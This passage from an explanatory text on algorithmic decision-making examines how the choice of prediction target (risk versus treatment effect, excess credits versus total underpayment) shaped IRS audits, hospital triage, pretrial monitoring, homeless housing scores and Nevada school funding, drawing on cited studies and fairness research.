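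The researchers used each model to select 0.644% of taxpayers for audit, the average audit rate in those years. Some models predicted whether a person had underpaid by more than $200, and others predicted the amount underpaid. The simplest used linear discriminant analysis, an older method similar to the one the IRS has used. The others included random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees and can capture more complicated patterns.

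| Target and model | Unpaid tax found | Audits that found no substantial underpayment | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether tax was underpaid, discriminant analysis | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Whether tax was underpaid, random forest | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| How much was underpaid, random forest | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

When the random forest predicted whether someone had underpaid tax, it made fewer mistakes than the older method but found half as much money. It selected nobody in the top fifth of incomes for audit. When the same kind of model predicted the amount underpaid, it found more than three times as much money, and its audits mostly rose with income.

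Much of the difference arises because small errors on simple returns are easier to predict, so a target that counts all errors equally directs audits towards poorer people. Suppose a poorer taxpayer has a 95% chance of having underpaid by $500, and a richer one has a 40% chance of having underpaid by $50,000. A model that predicts whether someone underpaid would rank the poorer taxpayer first, while a model that predicts the expected underpayment would rank the richer one first, at $20,000 compared with $475.

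Fairness constraints helped much less than changing the target. When Black and colleagues required the random forest to catch underpayers at equal rates in every income group, the unpaid tax it found fell from $3.05 billion to $0.69 billion, and it still audited too few of the richest taxpayers. Requiring that audit rates never fall as income rises cost only $50 million in detected unpaid tax, but the model made only as many high-income audits as the rule required.

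A drawback of predicting the amount underpaid is that almost a quarter of the resulting audits would fall on people who had underpaid by little or nothing. Audits take time, cause stress, and can delay refunds that people may need for rent. If the IRS cared most about leaving honest taxpayers alone, it could reasonably prefer to predict whether someone had underpaid instead.

The gain also depends on the budget. Auditing a return from the richest tenth of taxpayers costs up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, which the IRS does by post. Black and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a fixed budget of $125 million, their estimate of what the IRS actually spent on examinations. This time, auditing the people with the largest predicted underpayments found $2.2 billion, while auditing those most likely to have underpaid found $3.7 billion. When the researchers instead ranked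 people by return per dollar of audit cost, almost all the audits fell on low-income taxpayers whichever target they used, which shows that a decision rule can undo the effect of a better target.

Those low costs partly reflect the IRS's own procedures, which treat a failure to answer its letter as an admission of error. Black and colleagues cite a study of postal audits of low-income workers in which up to 75% went against the taxpayer because the reply was missing or insufficient or the letter was undeliverable. A model trained on such audits would partly predict who doesn't answer their mail.

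### Which underpayment to look for

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. They analysed about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly from the 2014 tax year. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated each person's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood, and checked the method against records where people had stated their own race. They reported a range because these estimates are imperfect.

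Much of the gap was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low-paid workers. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax people owe, the government pays them the difference. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audits claimants more than most people. But even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants.

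EITC claimants can underpay by claiming too much credit or by hiding income. According to public documents, the IRS designed its main program for auditing them to catch excessive credit claims. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate what would happen if the IRS looked for all unpaid tax instead. To separate the effect of the target from the effect of prediction errors, they also simulated an "oracle", an imaginary selection method with exact data on how much each person underpaid. They kept the share of claimants audited the same in every simulation.

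| How the IRS selects EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted excess credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True excess credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reversed the gap because different groups tend to make different errors. In the random audits, 26.6% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a child or other dependant, compared with 16.3% of other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that marriage rates contribute to this difference, because someone who helps to raise an unmarried partner's child often can't claim for that child. The largest sums, however, were owed by people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and few of them were Black.

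Prediction errors added to the gap. If excess credits had been known exactly, the audit rate for Black claimants would have been 1.08 percentage points higher than for others. With predicted amounts, the difference grew to 1.75 points. One possible reason is that the IRS uses birth records to check claims for children, and the records for Black taxpayers' children are more likely to lack information about the father.

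The choice between predicting whether people underpaid and predicting how much mattered for income, but it did not drive this racial gap. A developer who had read only the earlier study might have switched to predicting the amount of excess credit and expected the disparity to shrink. But that amount still measures credit errors, so the IRS would have kept looking for the same kind of mistake.

Looking for all unpaid tax would take more work. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS an average of $369.70, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. Under the new target, returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93% of EITC audits, and total examination costs would rise almost tenfold. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax found would exceed the extra cost, but they expect the IRS would have to audit fewer claimants at first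 because it has too few trained staff.

A government might still want to focus on excess credits, since these are payments people weren't entitled to. The federal budget office lists the EITC among programs with a high risk of improper payments. Elzayn and colleagues reply that Congress has not told the IRS to put credit errors ahead of other unpaid tax, so prioritizing them remains the agency's own policy choice.

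### The tax agency's response

In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, then chair of the Senate Finance Committee, IRS Commissioner Werfel wrote that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. The IRS was considering whether to select cases on "broader tax issues" instead of excess EITC claims. The committee's *Readout of Briefing with IRS Commissioner Werfel* reports that he later confirmed the disparity and said the agency had begun to change its algorithms. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity (2024) reported that the IRS and the Treasury had also confirmed the disparity in their own research.

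It isn't clear how much of this change has lasted. A later letter to Acting Commissioner Bessent, published by the Senate Finance Committee, warned that staff and funding cuts were moving audits back towards people on low and middle incomes. It gave the audit rate as 0.7% for EITC returns and 0.6% for people earning between $500,000 and $1 million. CBS News's *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reported that the IRS lost thousands of auditors and other staff, and that audits brought in $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year. In September 2026, Hood's *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* reported that audits were still concentrated at the two ends of the income scale.

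These figures cover income and revenue, so they can't show whether the new algorithms narrowed the racial gap. The loss of auditors makes the better target harder to use, because business income takes more time and skill to check than a claim for a child.

### Comparing candidate targets

Both cases suggest a procedure for choosing a target. The team first lists every recorded quantity that could plausibly stand in for the construct, including those that would take some effort to collect. For the hospital, the list would include total cost, avoidable cost, the number of active conditions and test results such as blood pressure. The list also makes it harder for the team to switch targets without noticing.

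Next, the team checks each candidate for construct validity, which is how well it measures the concept it stands for. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarise. The table applies the seven parts to cost as a measure of health need.

| Part | What to ask | Cost as a measure of need |
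|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, because sicker people usually cost more |
| Content validity | Does it cover every relevant aspect of the construct? | No, because it leaves out illness that nobody treated |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the construct? | Overall, but Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients |
| Discriminant validity | What else does it capture? | Access to care and the kind of treatment people receive |
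| Predictive validity | Does it predict other outcomes related to the construct? | Partly, though other targets do better at finding future flare-ups |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what experts already know about the construct? | No, because people with worse test results should not appear equally healthy |
| Consequential validity | What happens if people use it? | Sicker Black patients lose places to healthier white patients |

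A team that checked only face validity would have approved cost as the target. Cost might also have passed a convergent validity check across all patients, since cost and illness rise together, so the team needs to repeat the check within each group. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that depends on the setting; cost would be a good target if the hospital were only planning its budget. The team should also check reliability, or whether the measure gives similar results when repeated.

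The team then trains a model on each remaining candidate target, keeping the people, features and method the same so that any difference comes from the target. It ranks a held-out group with each model and selects as many people as the institution has places for. The number of places matters because two models can rank most people similarly but put different people in the top 3%. For each selected group, the team records its make-up and how well it does on all the other candidate targets, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

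Anyone choosing a target should also count how many individual decisions depend on it. Several equally defensible models can treat the same person differently, which researchers call "multiplicity". Watson-Daniels and colleagues extended the idea from models with the same target to models with different ones. On the hospital data, changing the weights on the three targets could flip the decision for nearly 5% of patients, compared with just over 1% to just over 2% when switching between almost equally accurate models of a single target.

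Watson-Daniels and colleagues call people who are selected under any weighting "stable". When the programme had room for 10% of patients, more than half of those it chose were stable. The hospital could justify their places without deciding which target was best. For everyone else, it would have to explain why it preferred one target to another, and it might want a doctor to review those cases.

*FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) is an online simulator that demonstrates this comparison, which people without technical training can find hard to picture. The user imagines hiring for a job and uses sliders to set how much a "good" employee needs memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and self-restraint. The simulator uses these weights to score real people on their results from eleven cognitive tests, labels 100 people from the top 15% as good employees, and trains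 a model to find others like them. The user does this twice with different weights, then compares the gender, age, education and nationality of the people each model selects.

Gala and colleagues report that the selected groups often differ sharply. But the simulator has no data on anyone's job performance, so it can show that a definition matters but not which definition is right. They suggest that a real employer could replace the sliders with measures such as sales, time to promotion or the opinions of several managers. They have not yet tested whether using the simulator changes how people build or buy hiring models.

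A team could misuse the comparison by picking whichever target selects the most balanced-looking set of people. Watson-Daniels and colleagues chose their weights to maximise the number of Black patients selected, which is reasonable when each target has some merit. With a bad target, the same approach could give each group the right number of places but choose the wrong people within each group. The validity checks therefore need to come before the comparison.

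American law gives companies another reason to compare targets. If a model disadvantages one racial group, a company may have to replace it with an equally effective model that disadvantages the group less. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, by Black, Naidu and colleagues, describes a search for such a model at Upstart, an online lender. The investigators avoided methods that use race to adjust a model, because those methods can be illegal. They tried many combinations of features, which took so long that Upstart updated its model before they finished. Comparing targets also avoids the legal problem, because the team uses race only to evaluate the finished models.

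## Deciding whether to predict risk or the effect of acting

An institution can select the wrong people to help even if its model's target measures need perfectly. A hospital that knew exactly who would be sickest next year still wouldn't know whose health its extra nurses could improve. Predicting risk means estimating what will happen to people if nobody acts, whereas deciding whom to help most requires estimating how much difference acting would make for each person. An agency with 50 places and 500 candidates can choose very different people depending on which of these its model predicts.

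### Two possible outcomes for each person

Statisticians describe the difference using potential outcomes. Let Y be 1 if something bad happens to a person, such as losing their home, and 0 if it doesn't. Y(0) is the value Y would take if the institution did nothing, and Y(1) is the value it would take if the institution acted. X stands for the recorded facts about the person, and E[ · | X] for the average among people with the same recorded facts. The baseline risk is E[Y(0)|X]. The treatment effect, expressed as a reduction in risk, is E[Y(0) − Y(1)|X].

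*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* contrasts two rules for choosing people:

- Risk rule: act if E[Y(0)|X] > t
- Effect rule: act if E[Y(0) − Y(1)|X] > t

The cut-off t usually depends on the number of places, and it can differ between the rules. In the paper, a higher Y means a better outcome, so Y(1) comes first in the second rule's subtraction. When Y is a harm, Y(1) has to come second.

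Nobody ever sees both outcomes for the same person. If an agency houses someone, it can't also observe what would have happened to them on the street. And many models predict neither quantity, because developers train them on everyone in the records, including people who got help. If a share p of people with facts X got help in the past, and nothing unrecorded influenced who got it, the model learns a blend:

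E[Y|X] = (1 − p) × E[Y(0)|X] + p × E[Y(1)|X]

The blend goes out of date when p changes. If a successful pilot programme loses its funding, a model trained while it was running will underestimate everyone's risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* cites a warning about the opposite error, "zombie predictions" that overestimate the risk of releasing defendants because they are based on records from before reforms.

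### When the two rules pick different people

Suppose help would lower one person's risk of a bad outcome from 80% to 75%, and another's from 50% to 20%. An agency with one place to give would choose the first person if it ranked people by risk, but the second if it ranked them by how much help would lower their risk.

Now suppose there are 100 people like the first, all in group A, and 100 like the second, all in group B. The agency has 100 places.

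| Invented figures | Nobody gets help | Risk rule (group A gets help) | Effect rule (group B gets help) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes in group A | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| Bad outcomes in group B | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Total | 130 | 125 | 100 |
| Gap between the groups | 30 | 25 | 60 |

The effect rule prevents 30 bad outcomes and the risk rule only five, but the effect rule also doubles the gap between the groups. Every estimate in the example is correct, so the agency can't choose between the rules by testing the model's accuracy. The agency should also find out why the help does so little for group A. If the help consists of appointments across town and few people in group A have a car, changing the help might do more good than changing the rule.

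The two rules can agree. If help cut everyone's risk by a quarter, the first person's would fall by 20 points and the second's by 12.5, so both rules would put the first person ahead. Whether they agree depends on how the effect varies with the risk, and an agency can't assume that the two rise together. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* describes an American programme that requires some unemployed people to attend job services, choosing those most likely to use up their benefits. Research from 2003 examined a model that predicted this better than earlier models in other states, but the length of time it predicted someone would stay on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped them.

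Many institutions can only offer help or recommend it, which adds another step. Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, separates how people respond to an offer from how much they gain if they accept. For people with the same facts, the effect of an offer is roughly

effect of the offer = increase in the share who take up the help × effect of the help

In the invented example, suppose an offer raises take-up by 80 percentage points in group A but 10 in group B. The offer then prevents four bad outcomes per 100 people in group A and three in group B, so the order reverses and group A benefits more. Zhou studied reminders to renew SNAP, the American food benefit, and found that targeting them without regard to fairness could produce substantial gaps in access. Among nonwhite recipients, those who would benefit most from staying enrolled were less reliably the ones who responded to a reminder. An agency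 facing this problem might do better to simplify the renewal form than to refine its targeting.

### The patients who looked safe

In 1995 Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was working on models to help doctors decide whether to admit pneumonia patients to hospital or treat them as outpatients. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) reports that his neural network predicted deaths well, with an AU-ROC of 0.86. But a second algorithm produced readable rules from the same data, and one of them was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

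The likely explanation, according to doctors, was that they often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept many of them alive. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that made these patients look low-risk.

The blend formula shows how this happens. In the invented figures below, Y(0) is a patient's outcome if the hospital sends them home, and Y(1) is their outcome if it admits them.

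| Invented figures | Patients with asthma | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Would die if sent home | 30% | 10% |
| Would die if admitted | 5% | 8% |
| Share admitted in the past | 95% | 50% |
| Deaths in the records | 6.25% | 9% |
| Reduction in risk from admission | 25 points | 2 points |

The model learns the fourth row and ranks the asthma patients as safer. Ranking patients by their risk at home or by how much they gain from admission would have put the asthma patients first, since they have three times the risk at home and gain far more from admission. More records from the same hospital would contain the same pattern, and testing the model on held-back records would only confirm it.

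In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) expect similar trouble in most serious uses of prediction. If a problem is important enough for an institution to build a model, its staff are probably already doing something about it, and the data reflect the effects of their actions.

### Whether this is a failure of accuracy or of fairness

Tal calls the underlying fault target specification bias, a gap between the quantity a decision-maker has in mind and the quantity that even perfect labels would record. Decision-makers usually have a counterfactual in mind, meaning what would happen under conditions that don't actually hold. The doctors wanted to know which patients would die if all of them received the same care, but the labels recorded which patients died after receiving different care.

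This differs from the errors developers usually look for, such as a clerk recording a survivor as dead, a laboratory test missing a disease, or a team using a different kind of quantity as a proxy, like cost for illness. In the pneumonia case, the label and the target were both deaths, and Tal has no reason to think the hospital miscounted them, so picking a better label wouldn't have solved the problem.

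Tal borrows a remedy from metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of a second refers to a caesium atom undisturbed by magnetic fields, gravity or heat. No laboratory has such an atom, so physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal and report the clock's accuracy with that uncertainty included. Tal wants developers to similarly state what they would hold equal across patients, investigate how real care differed from that, and report accuracy against the counterfactual target with a margin of error.

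Much of the research on fair machine learning treats accuracy and fairness as separate properties that developers may have to trade off. Tal argues that target specification bias damages both, so correcting it improves both. That seems right for the asthma patients. They faced a real risk at home that the records couldn't show, and the network would have misjudged it. Developers could make this mistake without being prejudiced, and recognizing it doesn't require a theory of fairness.

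The argument is less convincing as a general account, because Tal allows criteria of fairness into the definition of the target. A fairer model is then more accurate by definition. This is harmless in his skin cancer example, where the target is the diagnosis patients would get if doctors diagnosed Black and white people equally reliably. Everyone involved still wants to know who has cancer. But suppose one university wants to predict the grades applicants would earn if they had all gone to equally good schools, and another wants to predict the grades they will actually earn. The universities disagree about what admissions are for, and neither could settle that disagreement by calling its model more accurate.

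Even with correct estimates, an agency has to decide who should get help. The agency with groups A and B knew everyone's risk with and without help, and still had to weigh 25 additional bad outcomes against a wider gap. Tal's argument is conceptual. He reports no trial in which developers corrected a model this way and measured the result, and he acknowledges that methods for reporting counterfactual accuracy are at an early stage in machine learning.

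### Electronic monitoring in Cook County

When the action is a burden, the wrong rule harms different people. Supervised release lets a defendant go home before trial under conditions. A pilot in Queens, New York, included counsellors and social services, but in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, supervised release meant electronic monitoring. For a time, the county used a grid based on the Public Safety Assessment, the tool from the Dane County trial. The grid combined a defendant's risk scores for missing a hearing and committing a new crime, and recommended supervision when they were high enough.

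This is the risk rule. The county used the scores to allocate monitoring, but they predict what a defendant would do if released without conditions, not how monitoring would change the defendant's behaviour. As far as Zhou could tell, nobody had used data to choose the grid's thresholds.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* draws on Zhou's work to estimate how much supervision reduced missed hearings for defendants of different races at each level of risk. Supervision worked slightly better for riskier defendants, so within each racial group the grid tended to pick people on whom it had more effect. But the average effect was larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or white Hispanic ones. If the county strictly followed the grid, it would impose the same supervision on a Black defendant and an equally risky white non-Hispanic defendant, even though it had less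 reason to expect supervision to bring the Black defendant to court.

The effect rule takes places in housing or medical care away from people who would benefit little from them, but it would spare people from monitoring that has little effect on them. The paper argues that designers who think high-risk people deserve more scrutiny should defend that view on moral grounds instead of assuming that the extra scrutiny is efficient.

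Zhou also searched for the grid that would do the least total harm, counting a missed hearing as five times as bad as supervising a defendant. The new grid had to use the same two scores and recommend the strictest supervision for the same share of defendants, about 18%. It also could not recommend supervising one defendant while passing over another who scored higher on both.

| Recommendation grid | Largest plausible gap between groups in supervision |
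|---|---|
| The county's | 5.7 percentage points |
| Cheapest single grid | 2.5 points |
| Separate grids by age | 2.2 or 2.3 points |

The gap more than halved even though Zhou hadn't programmed the computer to reduce it. The figures are worst cases because past defendants with the same scores had always received the same recommendation, so Zhou had to assume limits on how judges might respond to a different one.

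The analysis is also limited to defendants whom judges released. It assumes that the recorded facts, mainly age, charge and risk scores, capture whatever influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's attendance, but a judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the data. It also assumes that judges would keep responding to recommendations as they had before. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* cautions that its estimates can't support precise policy advice. Still, they are enough to show that the county should have examined the effect of monitoring before using a risk score to assign it.

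### The housing survey that became a decision rule

The history of the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) shows how a measure of need can end up being used to decide who gets which services. The VI-SPDAT is a questionnaire, not a machine-learning model. A caseworker asks a homeless person about their health, housing history and safety, and adds up points to get a score from 0 to 17.

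OrgCode and Community Solutions released the survey in 2013. OrgCode writes that they built it for triage, to help communities find the most vulnerable people quickly and then assess them properly. The alternatives at the time were to allocate housing first come first served, by luck, or as a reward for good behaviour. The federal housing department had recently begun to require a central intake system in each area, and the survey was free. *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (Moses and Oliva, 2022) reports that communities in at least 39 states were using it by 2015.

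Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data*, set out the recommendations attached to the adult version:

| Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | No housing |
| 4–7 | Rapid re-housing, which provides a short-term subsidy |
| 8 or more | Permanent housing with support services |

The bands are used to choose a treatment from a measure of risk, on the assumption that the most vulnerable people need the most intensive housing and people with low scores need none. But Wilkey and colleagues cite earlier research that found no evidence of a link between someone's score and how well they would manage in a particular kind of housing. Someone with a score of 3 might need only a month's rent to get off the street.

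It isn't clear that the survey measured risk well either. Moses and Oliva report that one study found that the version for young people predicted who would return to homelessness, but another found that the adult version didn't. One reason may be that the survey relies on what people are willing to tell a stranger. The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) describes Chantel Jones, a Black woman in Los Angeles who at first scored too low for housing. She later retook the survey with a case manager she trusted, said more about her drinking and mental health, and scored higher. About a year later she moved into a studio apartment.

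Such reticence may affect some groups more than others. Wilkey and colleagues analysed data from communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington and found that, among single adults, white people were more likely than people of colour to score in the top band. Race predicted the answers on 11 of the survey's 16 subscales. They found no such gap in the top band for families. KNKX, a Washington radio station, reported that the company behind the study called the gap in single adults' average scores "small" but statistically significant.

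The Markup found larger differences in Los Angeles, where it analysed more than 130,000 surveys. In 2021, 67% of white people under 25 scored in the highest-priority group, compared with 56% of Latino and 46% of Black people of that age. Among older adults the figures were 39%, 35% and 33%. These gaps may not have led to similar gaps in who received housing. A 2018 report by the Los Angeles homelessness agency found that Black people were slightly over-represented in its permanent housing programmes. The Markup also couldn't distinguish people the agency had placed from people who had found homes on their own.

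Some communities stopped using the survey early. *VI-SPDAT will no longer be used* (2020), from Hennepin County, Minnesota, which includes Minneapolis, cites the research by Wilkey and colleagues as one reason. In December 2020, OrgCode announced that it would phase the survey out. It later explained that communities had relied on the score alone to match people to housing, even though the survey's name includes "Decision Assistance Tool". It agreed with critics that it had never designed the survey with racial or gender equity in mind.

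OrgCode is right that agencies repurposed a triage tool to allocate housing, and that critics often judged the tool by how well it did that. But its score bands already linked each range of scores to a type of housing, so a busy agency could treat the score as a housing decision without departing far from the instructions.

The phase-out took much longer than planned. OrgCode expected a transition of a year or two when it announced the change in *The Time Seems Right*. Los Angeles still relied on the survey in February 2023 because it had no replacement ready. San Diego was still using it in January 2025, as the Regional Task Force on Homelessness' *VI-SPDAT Messaging* (2025) shows. The Ohio Balance of State Continuum of Care, a network that includes most of the state's less populous counties, did not announce a replacement until May 2025, in its *Common Assessment Tool Transition Announcement*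 (2025).

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues think problems like these are built into a whole category of systems, which they call predictive optimization. Predictive optimization uses machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, then bases a decision about that individual on the prediction. COMPAS fits the definition. A model that copies teachers' past essay grades doesn't, because it doesn't predict a future event. The VI-SPDAT doesn't either, because people wrote its scoring by hand.

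They searched 387 news reports, papers, web pages and other sources and found 47 possible examples. They chose eight that were consequential, still in use and well enough documented to study, and checked each for seven flaws.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, which tutoring won't prevent |
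| The target doesn't match the construct | Clients' ratings of tutors reflect prejudice as well as teaching |
| The training data don't match the place of use | In some courts, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the Public Safety Assessment |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A simple model with two features is about as accurate as COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
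| Technical fixes can't remove differences between groups | If groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated model can't give them equal false positive rates |
| People can't contest decisions effectively | Defendants can't correct errors in the criminal records that COMPAS uses |
| People adapt to the system | Job applicants fill their résumés with keywords from the advertisement |

The first flaw is confusing risk with the effect of acting. Wang and colleagues add that acting on a prediction can change the outcome itself. For example, setting high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely. Prediction also favours actions that are easy to connect to a risk score, such as detention, so a court may never try simpler ways of helping defendants come to their hearings.

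They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They conclude that institutions should presume such systems illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise, whereas in practice outsiders have had to prove that each one does harm. They hold a system only to the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developer promised. They also publish 27 questions for a developer to answer before deployment.

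The evidence is concrete for six of the seven flaws in COMPAS, but partial or circumstantial for all seven in Velogica, a life insurance score. Partial or circumstantial evidence can come from a similar product or from the researchers' own reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the lack of concrete evidence to developers' secrecy. Finding a flaw also doesn't show how much damage it does. The table supports making developers answer the questions, but it doesn't show that most developers would fail.

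Their strongest claim is that they found no problem for which prediction alone identifies the best action. They were answering an earlier argument by Kleinberg and colleagues that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast is enough for that decision because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain and everybody knows it keeps you dry.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* describes a possible exception in Los Angeles County, where researchers predict who is about to become homeless so that the county can offer them a large cash payment. If the payment prevents homelessness for almost everyone, then Y(1) is close to zero for everyone, so the treatment effect nearly equals the baseline risk and the two rules give the same list. Showing that the payment works that well still requires evidence about its effects.

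### Reasons to keep predicting risk

An institution may have good reason to help the people who are worst off even if others would gain more. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* accepts this, provided the institution states that aim openly. The US housing department requires communities to give priority to the most vulnerable, so a local agency may not be free to give priority to those who would gain most.

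Moses and Oliva defend this priority with an example: someone who could find a home within a week shouldn't come before someone who might die without one. Most people would agree, but both rules would give the first person low priority, because that person has a low risk and would also gain little from help. The hard choice is between the person whose risk falls from 80% to 75% with help and the one whose risk falls from 50% to 20%. To choose the first, an agency has to value each point of reduction in that person's risk more than six times as highly as a point of reduction in the other's. That may be defensible when the risk is death, but it is harder to defend when the help barely works. If the agency wrote the weight down, people could at least argue about it. An agency could also compromise by multiplying each person's expected benefit by a weight for need.

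A more practical objection is that treatment effects are hard to estimate. Without a randomised trial, analysts have to assume that nothing unrecorded, such as a caseworker's impression of a client, affected both who got help and how they fared. For each kind of person, they also need some who got help and some who didn't. Helping one person also mustn't change what happens to another, but a job programme may give one applicant a job that another would otherwise have got.

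Even with a randomized trial, estimating the effect of help takes more people than estimating risk. If half of those who get no help have a bad outcome, following 400 of them estimates the risk with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If an agency instead helps a random 200 of the 400 and compares the two halves, the standard error of the effect is about five points, and the agency would need roughly 1,600 people to reduce it to 2.5. The effect is also usually smaller than the risk, so the same error matters more.

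This is a good reason to start with risk, but predicting risk can have the same difficulty. If nearly every pneumonia patient with asthma goes to intensive care, the records contain almost no information about how they do at home. A team can estimate baseline risk easily only when many people in its records got no help. Good estimates of effects don't guarantee good decisions either. In one large pilot, researchers gave a tool that suggested the most effective employment programme for each jobseeker to randomly chosen caseworkers, who largely ignored it.

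The last objection to the critique is that decisions without a model may be worse. Moses and Oliva warn that when caseworkers have complete discretion, a person's chance of housing can depend on which caseworker they get, and nothing checks that caseworker's prejudices. Wang and colleagues agree that human judgment is inconsistent and often biased, and that written rules can be crude or reflect the influence of well-organised groups. They accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms. But they didn't measure how the eight systems they studied compared with the decisions people would otherwise have made.

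Studies of outcomes have found mixed results. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which advisers who used data to guide students raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out found little or no effect. The Georgia State trial tested a whole advising programme, so prediction may explain only part of the increase.

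Wang and colleagues suggest several alternatives, including simple written rules and, for scarce resources, a partial lottery, in which an agency sets a minimum standard of need and draws names from everyone who meets it. They think a lottery would be wrong for bail, where people in the same position have a strong claim to the same treatment. For housing or tutoring, the agency could also use the lottery to learn whom its help benefits most, because chance would decide which qualified applicants got a place and the agency could compare them with those who did not.

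## Checking a model before reusing it for another purpose

An institution that already has a working model may reuse it for a new decision without ever choosing between risk and effect. Reuse is cheap because somebody has already paid for the data, training and tests. But those tests cover only the original decision, so the institution can first compare the old use with the new one on seven points. The table makes this comparison for the sales firm whose personnel department wants to use a budget-planning forecast to choose managers.

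| Point | Planning the budget | Choosing managers |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much will the staff sell next year? | Who would manage other people well? |
| Population | All sales staff | Staff who want to be managers |
| Action | The firm adjusts its spending | The firm promotes one person and passes over others |
| Cut-off | None | The top few scores |
| Cost of each error | Small, because errors about individuals partly cancel out in the total | A good candidate misses a promotion, or a team gets a bad manager |
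| Time horizon | One year | Several years |
| Incentive to change the inputs | Little | Staff chase easy sales to raise their scores |

The question the model answers matters most. If the new decision depends on a different question, the old accuracy figures don't apply, even if the other six points match well. A difference on another point usually means repeating some of the tests. If the population changes, the institution has to test the model on the new people. If the cut-off changes, it has to measure the error rates again, because lowering the cut-off for a "high" score reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

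Incentives are easy to overlook because people can start to behave differently while the model and its data stay the same. The check also covers more than the portability trap, because a model's use can change without the model moving to a new setting. In Nevada, the model stayed in the same schools, with the same pupils, while the state changed what it did with the scores.

### From warning teachers to allocating money

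Infinite Campus, a Minnesota company, sells software that schools use to record attendance, grades and behaviour. The software's early-warning system gives each pupil a "GRAD score" from 50 to 150. A lower score means the pupil is less likely to graduate on time. Lieberman (2024), in *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding*, reports that the algorithm was trained on 150 million student-years of records and weighs 75 factors, including test scores, household size and how often pupils and parents log in to check grades.

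Districts in several states use the score to find individual pupils who need attention. Since July 2023, Nevada has also used it to allocate school funding. The state pays schools a base amount for every pupil and adds 35% for each pupil who counts as "at risk".

| Point | Warning school staff | Allocating state money |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which pupils might not graduate on time? | How much extra money does each school need? |
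| Population | Pupils the staff already know | Pupils in every grade across the state, apart from those who qualify for certain other funding |
| Action | Someone looks into the pupil's situation | The district or charter school gets about $3,100 |
| Cut-off | Schools can choose their own | The lowest fifth of scores in the state |
| Cost of each error | A pupil misses out on help, or gets attention they didn't need | A school loses money, or gets money another school needed more |
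| Time horizon | The score can change daily | The score on 1 October helps set the next year's budget |
| Incentive to change the inputs | Staff want accurate warnings | Low scores bring in money |

The two questions are related, but the state can't tell from a pupil's chance of graduating what it would cost to improve that chance. Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 387* (2026), the state's school finance law, defines at-risk pupils as those "most in need of additional services and assistance to graduate". Need for help is closer to a treatment effect than to a baseline risk. David Knight, a professor of education finance, told Lieberman that no research shows how much more it costs to educate a pupil with a score of 72 than one with any other score. Paul Johnson, the chief financial officer of a rural district, questioned the goal because he thought schools might be responsible for more than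 whether pupils graduate, including their social and emotional development.

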